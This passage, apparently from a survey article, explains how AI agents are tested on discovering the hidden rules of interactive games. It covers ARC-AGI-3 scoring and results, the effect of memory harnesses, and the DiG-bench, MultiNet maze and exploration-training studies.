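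The designers also limited how much prior knowledge could help. A player can rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and collisions, and on the idea that some things move with a purpose. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and green doesn't mean "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new rules. The designers allowed random play at most one success in 10,000 attempts, but were more lenient with first levels. In the game code-named ls20, random play completes the first level once in 355 attempts.

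*ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it on their first attempt. It does not mean that a typical person completes them all. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35.

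### How the score works

The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it uses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The human figure is the median among first-time players who completed that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third three times as much.

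Suppose people typically need 10 actions for each of a game's five levels. An agent takes 10, 20, 10 and 20 actions on the first four levels and never completes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 5.5 / 15 ≈ 37%.

If it had matched people on all four levels, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%, the most an agent can get without completing the last level. The overall score is the average over all games.

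The score squares this ratio, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as people would earn only 1% for the level. In practice, the organisers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number, because testing a model already costs tens of thousands of dollars. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time before pressing a key. The score therefore rewards agents that learn a lot from each trial, however much computation they use.

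### From key presses to a rule

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses a simplified version of ls20 to explain how an agent could work out the game's rules. This version has a character, walls, a key, a door and an object that rotates the key. The player sees only coloured shapes and has four buttons to press.

The first press of key 4 moves the character one cell to the right. This suggests a rule, but after ten presses in different places, the character has moved six times and stayed put four times. The game involves no chance, so something must have been different when the character stayed put. All four times, there was a wall to its right. The rule becomes "key 4 moves the character one cell to the right unless there is a wall", and it applies everywhere on the grid, including places the character has never been.

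When the character reaches the rotating object, the key turns. The door unlocks once the key matches the shape of a pattern on the door, and the level ends when the character reaches the unlocked door. The player has to infer this goal too, because the only feedback is that the next level begins. Once the player knows the complete rule, they can plan the whole route before pressing anything.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes what later levels added in an early version of ls20. The second level introduced objects that refill a limited supply of steps, the third gave the key a colour as well as a shape, and the last hid part of the grid. The earlier rules continued to apply. A player who completes the first level with a wrong rule will therefore start the second level with the same wrong rule.

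### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed almost completely, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of their games, along with the models' descriptions of their reasoning.

Most often, a model correctly identified what an input did but didn't turn this into a general rule. In cd82, the player has to copy a small picture by turning a bucket of paint and dipping it. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated the bucket, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped the paint. It never worked out that it should turn the bucket to the right side before dipping it, and it scored zero. Most people managed this, and 8 of 11 completed the whole game.

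The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the Atari game Breakout and used its actions to test ideas that would make sense only in Breakout. In cd82, it tried ideas from falling-sand games and colour-filling puzzles. The adults in Liao and colleagues' study made a similar mistake with the false slider, but most soon corrected it.

In a third kind of failure, a model completes a level by luck and carries a mistaken assumption into the next. In ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough that the model still completed it in 37 actions. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, and the model kept clicking the outlines to fill them. It scored 2.04% for the game, because the first of seven levels is worth at most 1/28 of the total.

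Finding the right rule did not always help either. In the second level of ar25, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered at step 227 that it could move the axis of a mirror, but then drifted into inventing rules about punching holes. ARC Prize concludes that Claude tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 kept generating theories, some of them right, without settling on one. The comparison is somewhat uneven because GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the analysis relied on separate runs that prompted it to explain itself. Other AI models did the first reading of the recordings, and a person checked the findings.

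### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.5%. The table combines this figure with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7 |
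| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100 |

Less powerful models remained far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September.

Claude Opus 5 was the first model to do well on a substantial part of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had completed before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Such an equation covers every position at once, and Claude Opus 4.7 had lacked a rule that general in its failed runs.

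### What the model can remember

A stronger model and a different harness caused the jump to almost 100% in September. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the older parts when the record gets too long.

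ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning before each action made little difference, so most of the shortfall in the standard harness came from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the games. On the games that GPT-6 Astra completed in both harnesses, it used 49% less text in total with the Provider Adapter, presumably because it no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly.

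OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing old material tripled its score on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the model's official 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) identifies the 38.3% as a score on the public games, which are easier than the secret games used for the other two scores. The 38.3% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol played better than Claude Opus 5.

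The organisers originally excluded special harnesses because designers could build knowledge of particular games into them. In one early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, now distinguishes harnesses made for this benchmark, which remain off limits, from general settings available to every customer of a model's developer. ARC Prize reports results with both harnesses. The Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison with people, because they also remember their thinking from one move to the next.

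### Fewer actions than people

GPT-6 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. The strongest models tended either to misunderstand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected even successful AI systems to need far more exploration than people.

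The run had an advantage over people in the number of actions it took, but not in cost. It cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they completed.

GPT-6 Astra's notes help explain how it used so few actions. In the game s5i5, the player clicks controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured bars. The model wrote "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", which records what three of the 4,096 cells do. From then on, it could choose among a few named actions instead of thousands of possible clicks. It also planned with them, in notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify bars by colour.

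A high score still doesn't show how much of this ability came from practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on many artificial games that resemble the benchmark's. The secret games reduce this risk because many of their rules don't appear in the public games, but both sets share the same grid, inputs and style.

### Trying every untried action

Researchers have also built explicit methods for exploring the games. Rudakov and colleagues entered one in a 2025 preview competition with six games. Their program has no language model and needs no training. It works as follows:

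1. It divides the picture into connected areas of a single colour and treats each area as one place to click, so a picture with 30 areas has 30 candidate clicks instead of 4,096.
2. It ranks the areas in five groups, according to how much their size, shape and colour make them look like buttons.
3. It hides anything that looks like a status bar. Otherwise, a step counter would make every picture look new.
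4. It keeps a map of all the situations it has seen and which action led from one to another.
5. It picks an untried action from the top group in the present situation. If none is left, it takes the shortest known route to a situation that has one. When the top group runs out everywhere, it moves on to the next.

In runs of up to eight hours, with at most 96,000 actions per game, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it completed 19, compared with 9 for random play. On the three private games, systematic bookkeeping was more useful than a 2025 language model's knowledge. Under the 4,000-action limit, the program completed 10 of these games' levels, random play completed 6, and an agent that used the language model GPT-4.1 to write programs completed 5.

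The method fails when there are too many situations to visit. In ls20 it needed 124 actions for the first level and about 3,200 for the second, and never completed the third, which gave the key a colour. Suppose a level has 100 positions and the key can point in four directions. That makes 400 situations, so testing four actions in each takes 1,600 trials. If the key can also have four colours, it takes 6,400. The program has no rule such as "action 4 moves right unless there is a wall", so it has to test action 4 again in every situation. Rudakov and colleagues add that the method would also fail in games with random events or hidden information.

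The competition's winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, learned to predict which actions would change the picture, much as Zahavy and colleagues' agent learned which commands Zork would reject. StochasticGoose completed 18 levels of the private games and scored 12.58%, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes both it and the runner-up as searching widely and trying to complete levels by chance.

### Testing what the program cannot explain

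OPINE-World, Courtis and colleagues' system, looks for general rules. A language model writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do and when a level will end. The program must reproduce everything that has happened in the game so far, and when a prediction fails, the model repairs it. The system also keeps notes in ordinary language about ideas that are still too vague to turn into code.

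To decide what to test next, it counts the effects of each action on each type of object. Once it has divided the cases according to some feature of the situation, it measures the uncertainty of each group as

uncertainty = 1 − (number of times the most common effect occurred) / (number of trials + 1).

In the simplified ls20, six of the ten presses of key 4 moved the character. Over all ten, the formula gives an uncertainty of 1 − 6/11 ≈ 0.45. If the system separates the cases with and without a wall, the uncertainty falls to 1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14 for open cells and 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 for walls. Further trials that agree bring it closer to zero, so the agent can turn to something else. An action the agent has never tried in a given situation has an uncertainty of 1. URMAX, Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, also favours actions it has rarely tried, but it counts trials separately for each state, whereas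 OPINE-World can apply what it learns about one wall to all the others.

The agent also learns from plans that fail. In sp80, it predicted that filling three cups would complete the level. It filled all three and nothing happened, so it could rule out that goal and look for another.

Courtis and colleagues tested the system on the 25 public games, with up to 2,000 actions per game.

| Agent | Score (%) | Games completed |
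|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 1.5 | not given |
| OPINE-World without guided exploration, Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.2 | 12 |
| OPINE-World with Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4 | 20 |
| OPINE-World with GPT-5.5 | 84.3 | 21 |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.5% alone, but it could find the rules when it had a way to store them, check them and identify what was missing. This support cost about $17,300 for the 25 games and did not help equally in every case. In bp35, which only 2 of 14 people completed, the score was 37.2% with GPT-5.5 and 2.6% with Claude Opus 4.8.

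In the nine games where the full system and the version without guided exploration completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 different effects and the reduced version observed 449. Both wrote programs that explained nearly all the effects they had seen (99.9% and 96.4%, respectively). The reduced version failed mostly because it kept rearranging familiar objects and never triggered the effect it needed. In g50t, the full system completed all seven levels, while the reduced version completed none.

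Random exploration did not make up for the lack of guidance. In a shorter test with 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0% and the version without guidance scored 53.0%. When the researchers replaced a tenth of that version's plans with visits to random objects, its score fell to 39.5%. Guided tests can also waste actions. In tr87, the agent investigated an effect that had nothing to do with the goal, though it could not have known this beforehand.

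People designed OPINE-World, but Lehmann and Vahdati had models try to write their own harnesses in 27 separate runs. Scores on 20 games the models could not practice on ranged from zero to nearly 100%. After two rounds of revision, the average score had risen by only 2.8 points, too little to rule out chance.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar within single games when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs for finding routes, fighting, and predicting the guards' patrols, plus one that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize keeps these results separate from the main score because the people it tested had no such tools.

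### The organisers' limits

The ARC-AGI-3 score does not separate discovering rules from using them. An agent may fail a level because it never learned what a key does or because it could not plan a long enough route. Telling these causes apart would require a test that supplies the rules.

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress but does not consider the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize accepts that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and is considering how its next benchmark could test open-ended innovation.

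## Experiments that separate discovery from planning

In 2026, researchers tried two ways to find out whether an agent had failed at discovery or at planning. The first, which gave clearer results, was to explain the rules and let the agent play again. If it then won, it could plan well enough and had lacked only knowledge of the rules. The second was to put a familiar mechanism and an unfamiliar one in the same environment and see whether the agent failed only at the unfamiliar one.

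### Seventy games with hidden rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026), short for "Discovery in Games", presents 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The player sees a short string of characters, often a single line, and each action is a single character. The game lists the actions it currently accepts, fewer than ten in most games, so the player doesn't have to search for valid inputs. The hard part is finding out what each action does, under which conditions, and what counts as winning. For example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses in one game, and voles run away from beetles in another.

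Each game has 1 to 16 levels. Each level allows a limited number of steps, and a player who runs out loses a life. Many games also have a creative mode, a sandbox where experiments don't use up the level's steps. The sandbox usually starts from a different situation, so the player can't simply work out a solution there and copy it. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench doesn't lower the score for extra actions, because its designers wanted to allow experiments that provide information but don't advance the player towards the goal. They made the games by hand, sorted them into seven tiers by how hard models found them, and published only 21.

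In the game P-21, the player learns on the second level that pressing "." while holding an "n" builds a bridge. On the third level, this bridge is too short to cross a barrier three characters wide, "vvv". The player experiments in creative mode and finds that standing on a "~" while building makes the bridge three times as long. Back in the real game, the player can no longer win the current attempt, so they use up the remaining steps to restart the level. They then carry the "~" to the barrier, stand on it, build the long bridge and cross to the goal, "g".

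The third level uses only key presses the player already knows, but the player has to discover that one of them has a different effect in a particular place. Someone who loses this level may never have stood on the "~", or may know what it does but fail to get it to the barrier in time. The number of levels completed would be the same in both cases.

### Playing with and without the rules

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games when it had to find the rules itself. Battleday and colleagues then gave it a short description of each game's rules, and it won 69. The descriptions covered how each game worked and what counted as winning, but left out strategies and move sequences. For P-21, the description could have included the fact that a "~" triples the length of a bridge, but not that the player should carry one to the barrier.

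Once it knew the rules, Gemini could plan well enough to win 51 of the 52 games it had lost. In the remaining game, it completed two of the eight levels without the rules and seven with them. By comparison, a list of valid actions only about doubled the score of the small model that played cooking games.

Gemini also almost stopped using creative mode once it had the rules. This sandbox is for finding out what actions do, and the rules already covered most of that. If planning had been the main difficulty, Gemini might have kept using the sandbox for practice. This is weaker evidence than the number of wins, though, because a sandbox that starts from a different situation is a poor place to rehearse a solution.

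The description supplied both the goal and the effects of actions, so the experiment can't show which was harder to find. The description also saved Gemini from spending steps and lives on experiments. The researchers noticed that the model seemed to play worse as the record of a game grew longer, so part of the improvement may come from having less to keep track of. Most games had only one run per condition, and only Gemini received the rules. These limitations make the exact figures less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 18 wins to 69.

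### What models and people could win

Claude Opus 5 won 50 games without the rules, the most of any model, and Qwen 3.6 27B won one. Choosing the best model for each game raises the total only to 57, including 9 of the 20 games in the two hardest tiers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, notes that only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 won anything in the hardest tier, about 20% of the games, and guesses that models will match people by mid-2027. The tests ended in August 2026 and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so today's best models would probably win more.

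Clark compares the 20% with a human score of 100%, which means that for each game, at least one person won on their first attempt, not that the average player did. Battleday and colleagues recruited players partly through academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities, and used their results only to confirm that people could win the games. Some kept playing for over an hour without a break. A typical person might well win fewer games than Claude Opus 5.

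More elaborate harnesses made no difference. Prime Agent, which runs Claude Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but in the two hardest tiers it did no better than the same model in a basic harness. The basic harness already kept the record of the game and, where the developer allowed it, the model's earlier reasoning, so lost memory was probably not what held Claude Opus 5 back.

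### A familiar key and an unfamiliar switch

In November 2026, *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* introduced an early version of MultiNet v2.0, a set of mazes for comparing mechanisms without supplying rules. The model sees pictures of the whole maze from above and has to reach a goal. The instructions state the goal and list six actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle, and declare itself done), but don't explain what any object is for.

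Some mazes have a locked door, which the agent opens by standing on the key, picking it up, moving next to the door and toggling it. Others have a gate, which the agent opens by standing on a switch elsewhere in the maze and toggling the switch. Both barriers open with a single toggle from the right cell. The key is the same colour as its door, and any model has processed many descriptions of keys opening doors. The switch is only a circle on the floor, and nothing about it suggests a connection with a distant gate. The researchers argue that a model that can open doors but not gates must be able to see the maze, move around and carry out actions, so it fails because it doesn't know what the switch does.

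A program calculates the smallest number of actions needed to finish from any situation, which allows partial credit:

progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end / actions needed at the start).

A model that starts 80 actions from the goal and stops 60 actions from it has a progress score of 0.25. Picking up the right key counts as progress, while standing next to a goal that is behind a closed gate may count for very little.

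Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each tried 50 mazes, 35 of which had a switch and gate. Their 132 toggle actions opened a door 15 times, flipped a switch twice and did nothing the other 115 times. The paper gives these same totals for both the 105 episodes with a switch and all 150 episodes. The totals probably cover all 150, since the models also solved four mazes with doors and no switch. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tested later, solved 18 of 100 episodes.

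| Model | Solved without a switch (of 15) | Solved with a switch (of 35) | Forward moves that hit a wall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 7 |

In mazes of equal length, a switch and gate lowered GPT-6 Astra's progress by 0.57 and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.38, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the older models. The older models' progress had less room to fall because it was low in every maze.

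### Did the models fail to discover the switch?

The older models may have failed some mazes before the switch mattered, because a model that drives into a wall on half or more of its forward moves (last column of the table) has trouble seeing where it is or which way it faces. Still, these models stood on a working switch in 38 of the 105 episodes and flipped it in only two of them. If they had picked one of the six actions at random once in each of those 38 episodes, they would have flipped the switch in about six.

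The newer models provide better evidence because they seldom hit walls, and both solved switchless mazes that took more than 75 actions. In the mazes with a switch, they found the right objects but tried the wrong actions on them. GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and aimed 66 toggles at gates, as if they were doors, but never toggled a switch while standing on it. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pick up switches 108 times, and aimed one toggle at a switch and 199 at gates.

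Claude Opus 5.5 had similar trouble with keys. It tried to pick up a key from the neighbouring cell 570 times, and while standing on one only seven times. All eight of its failures in mazes without a switch ended with repeated attempts from the neighbouring cell. Agents pick things up that way in MiniGrid, the public software the mazes are based on, so the model may have been following a convention it had learned. This means the model also had something to discover about the supposedly familiar mechanism, which makes the comparison less clean. But it adds to the evidence that the model had trouble discovering how things worked.

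Repeating a familiar action is sensible up to a point. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, work out where that point lies in a puzzle about a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest 80% of the time, but in one version of the puzzle, 5% of chests have changed and open only with a hammer. After k failures with the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

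0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ),

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The best strategy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer. In the MultiNet mazes chance plays no part, so an agent has even less reason to repeat a failed action from the same cell. Claude Opus 5.5's 570 attempts average more than 11 per maze.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small language models on such puzzles. When the models' earlier training data had the hammer as the choice in one in 23 decisions made after two failures, 21 of 30 training runs learned to switch tools in time. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did, and the models became even less likely to try the hammer. Training could not reward the hammer when the models almost never used it, but it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked. With four to eight times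 as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. The same process might explain why a large model sticks to a convention, but nobody has shown that it caused the failures in the mazes.

### What happened when the researchers explained the mechanisms

The direct test would be to tell the models how the switch works, as Battleday and colleagues told Gemini the rules. The MultiNet researchers tried an explanation in a pilot study, and it didn't help. They ran the three older models on 15 other mazes, for a total of 45 episodes for each version of the set-up. The basic version gave the models a picture and a text description of the maze, and pictures of the three previous steps.

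| Version | Episodes solved (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Basic version, mechanisms not explained | 27 |
| With an explanation of each mechanism | 25 |
| With three turns of chat history | 15 |
| Without the pictures of previous steps | 14 |
| Without the text description of the maze | 5 |

If not knowing the mechanisms had been the main obstacle in these 15 mazes, explaining them should have led to more solves. A difference of two could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement like Gemini's.

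However, the pilot neither confirms nor refutes the researchers' conclusion about the switch. An explanation of switches can help only in mazes that have one, and the paper doesn't give the number of pilot mazes that did. The models also saw an example of a completed maze, which may already have shown them how some mechanisms worked. The researchers didn't test the explanation in the 50 main mazes, with models that saw only pictures, or with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

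In the pilot, removing the text description of the maze cut the number of solves from 27 to 5, which shows how much the models relied on it. The main test left the description out on purpose, so that the models would have to infer each action's effect by comparing pictures. A model might therefore flip a switch and not notice that a gate had opened. This can't explain GPT-6 Astra's failures, because Astra never flipped a switch. Astra might still have misjudged what the circle was or whether it was standing on it.

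Memory is another possible cause. Each request to a model was separate and included only the three previous pictures, the actions taken at those steps, and a written summary of events such as picking up a key. The summary seems to have left out failed attempts, because 472 of the 2,599 prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 received were identical to the one before. A model that had tried to pick up a switch five steps earlier would have no record of it and might reasonably try again. Adding history doesn't always help, since the pilot's version with three turns of chat history did worse than the basic one, but the researchers didn't test a complete record.

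Besides being less familiar than the key, the switch has no matching colour and opens something at a distance. The agent must also stand on the switch to toggle it, whereas it toggles a door from beside it. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* acknowledges that the finding depends on one unfamiliar mechanism and that other designs would strengthen it. No people played the mazes, so nobody knows how often a first-time player would think of standing on the circle and toggling it.

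GPT-6 Astra failed to discover the switch in the sense that it never tried the action that opens the gate. It is unclear whether this was due to poor reasoning, the pictures or the short memory. An informative experiment would add one sentence to its prompt, explaining that toggling a switch while standing on it opens the gate, and change nothing else. If the model then solved most of the 35 mazes, it had lacked only that knowledge. If it still failed, it would also have trouble seeing the maze or planning a route through it.

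### Why the same models do well in other games

GPT-6 Astra achieved its almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 under very different conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that models receive each frame of those games as text. GPT-6 Astra also kept its reasoning from one action to the next, and ARC Prize measured a much lower score when it did not. In the MultiNet mazes, it received pictures and had no record of its earlier reasoning.

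Battleday and colleagues tested the effect of the format more directly by rewriting five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules. It took an average of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were nearly equal. Some of the original puzzles depend on the layout of the grid, so the new games were not exact copies. The rewriting may also have made them easier in other ways.

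Misleading expectations alone don't stop the newest models from doing well either, at least in text games they can replay. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with unfamiliar or counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not. The games list the valid actions, and the models played each game five or ten times in a row, with a harness that let them look back at earlier feedback. On a common scale, their best scores in each game averaged 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra. The best human scores averaged 84.3, though they came from different people in different games.

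Li and colleagues also describe a clear case of bad planning. In *Haunted Inn*, the player must give each guest a safe room without breaking taboos that the game doesn't explain in advance. In one run, Claude Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos but assigned rooms one at a time without looking ahead, which left a later guest without a safe room. The next time it played, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. Explaining the taboos would not have prevented the first mistake, because the model already knew them.

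## Language agents that explore before they are given a task

In DiG-bench, a player could leave the game at any point to experiment in a sandbox. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts all the experimenting at the start. Its agent explores an environment without a task, writes down what it has learned, and only then receives its task.

Exploring before a task is meant to prevent premature exploitation, or acting on old habits before learning how the present environment works. In one simulated kitchen, an agent had to pick up a mug, cool it with the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. A model trained only to complete tasks spent much of its 100 steps searching cupboards and drawers. It eventually found the mug, but used its last five steps entering "cool mug 1 with fridge 1" when it wasn't at the fridge, and the game returned "Nothing happens" each time. A model that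 had learned to explore, and had notes from doing so, finished the same task in seven steps.

The kitchen is from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Ye and colleagues also used ScienceWorld, where the agent does simple experiments such as heating and mixing substances, and TextCraft, where it gathers materials and combines them according to recipes it has to discover.

### Measuring what an agent has found

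Exploration Checkpoint Coverage is the share of an environment's checkpoints that an agent finds while exploring without a task:

coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints.

A checkpoint is a place, an object or an affordance. A program looks for each one in the game's text. An object counts when it appears in the game's response to an action by the agent, and an affordance counts only when the agent has successfully carried out the action.

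Suppose a small bedroom has 12 checkpoints:

- three places: the bed, the desk and the drawer
- three objects: a book on the bed, a lamp on the desk and a pencil in the drawer
- six affordances: taking the book, putting it down, switching on the lamp, opening the drawer, closing it and taking the pencil.

An agent that walks to the bed, takes the book and puts it back has found one place, one object and two affordances, so its coverage is 4/12, or 33%. If it then goes to the drawer, opens it and sees the pencil, its coverage rises to 7/12, or 58%. Picking up the book again doesn't increase coverage.

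### How much do models explore by themselves?

Ye and colleagues told several models to explore freely for up to 100 steps. To test how useful each model's findings were, they gave them to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the tasks. The last column of the table shows how much Qwen3-4B's success rate changed, averaged over the three environments.

| Explorer | Coverage in ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | TextCraft (%) | Change in task success (points) |
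|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 15.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 11.2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 29.3 | 20.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 32.8 | 12.9 | 10.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 | 38.7 | 57.6 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 82.5 | +8.6 |

Training on tasks made both small models explore less. In one bedroom, a task-trained model stopped after one step with 0% coverage. Its notes contained only general knowledge about households and a remark that it needed to explore.

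Agents that take about the same number of steps can differ widely in coverage. In ScienceWorld, LLaMA3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both took about 98 steps, but LLaMA covered 33.7% and Claude 89.3%.

Seven explorers were each tested in three environments. Their findings slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's success in the 16 cases where coverage was below 40% and raised it in the five where coverage was above 50%. Incomplete notes take up space in the prompt and may mislead the agent.

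Claude Opus 4.5 found 97% of the checkpoints in ALFWorld, but its notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate there by only 6.3 points, from 30.9% to about 37%. Most of Qwen3-4B's remaining failures therefore had a cause other than missing information, such as poor planning or an inability to use the notes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are now old, and Ye and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

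### Training a model to explore

The training uses a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same thing:

1. The model explores the same environment eight times, with a general instruction to explore and no task.
2. A program calculates the coverage of each attempt.
3. It compares each attempt with the others in its group, using the formula advantage = (coverage − group average) / group standard deviation.
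4. It adjusts the model so that the choices made in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

If four attempts cover 40% and four cover 60%, the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 10 points. The better attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If all eight cover 50%, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

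Ye and colleagues alternated exploration training with ordinary task training, in which an attempt scores 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. They used five task attempts for every exploration attempt. On ALFWorld, agents trained at this ratio succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.6% for agents trained only on tasks and 49.7% for agents trained only on exploration.

The model trained to explore found more than the task-trained one at every exploration budget tested. In the bedroom where the task-trained model had stopped immediately, the exploration-trained model took 49 steps and reached 87% coverage. It discovered that it could carry only one object at a time when it tried and failed to take a laptop while holding a book. It also learned that it had to open a drawer to see inside, and that "Nothing happens" was the reply to any invalid command.

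### Explore, summarise, act

When deployed, the agent first explores for a limited number of steps. It writes a summary of where things are, which actions work and under what conditions, and what failed. It then receives its task, with the summary in its prompt. Ye and colleagues call this Explore-then-Act. The table shows the success rates of Qwen3-4B without and with the exploration stage.

| Training | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | TextCraft (%) |
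|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 → 28.7 | 5.2 → 4.3 | 34.1 → 30.7 |
| Tasks only | 84.6 → 84.3 | 54.9 → 53.1 | 82.2 → 83.1 |
| Exploration only | 49.7 → 54.4 | 26.1 → 28.9 | 70.3 → 73.1 |
| Tasks and exploration | 90.5 → 92.7 | 55.2 → 56.9 | 85.9 → 89.0 |

Exploring first reliably helped only the models that had been trained to explore, and more of their improvement came from the training than from exploring first. Adding exploration to the training raised average success from 73.9% to 77.2% even when the agent went straight to its task, and exploring first added another 2.3 points. The success rates in the table don't include the number of steps the agent spends exploring.

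The agents' failures suggest why the training helped even without a separate exploration stage. When the task-trained model failed, 63.4% of its actions were repeats, and it never recovered from an error. When the model trained on both failed, 24.9% of its actions were repeats, and it recovered from 20.1% of its errors. It had apparently learned to try something else when a command didn't work.

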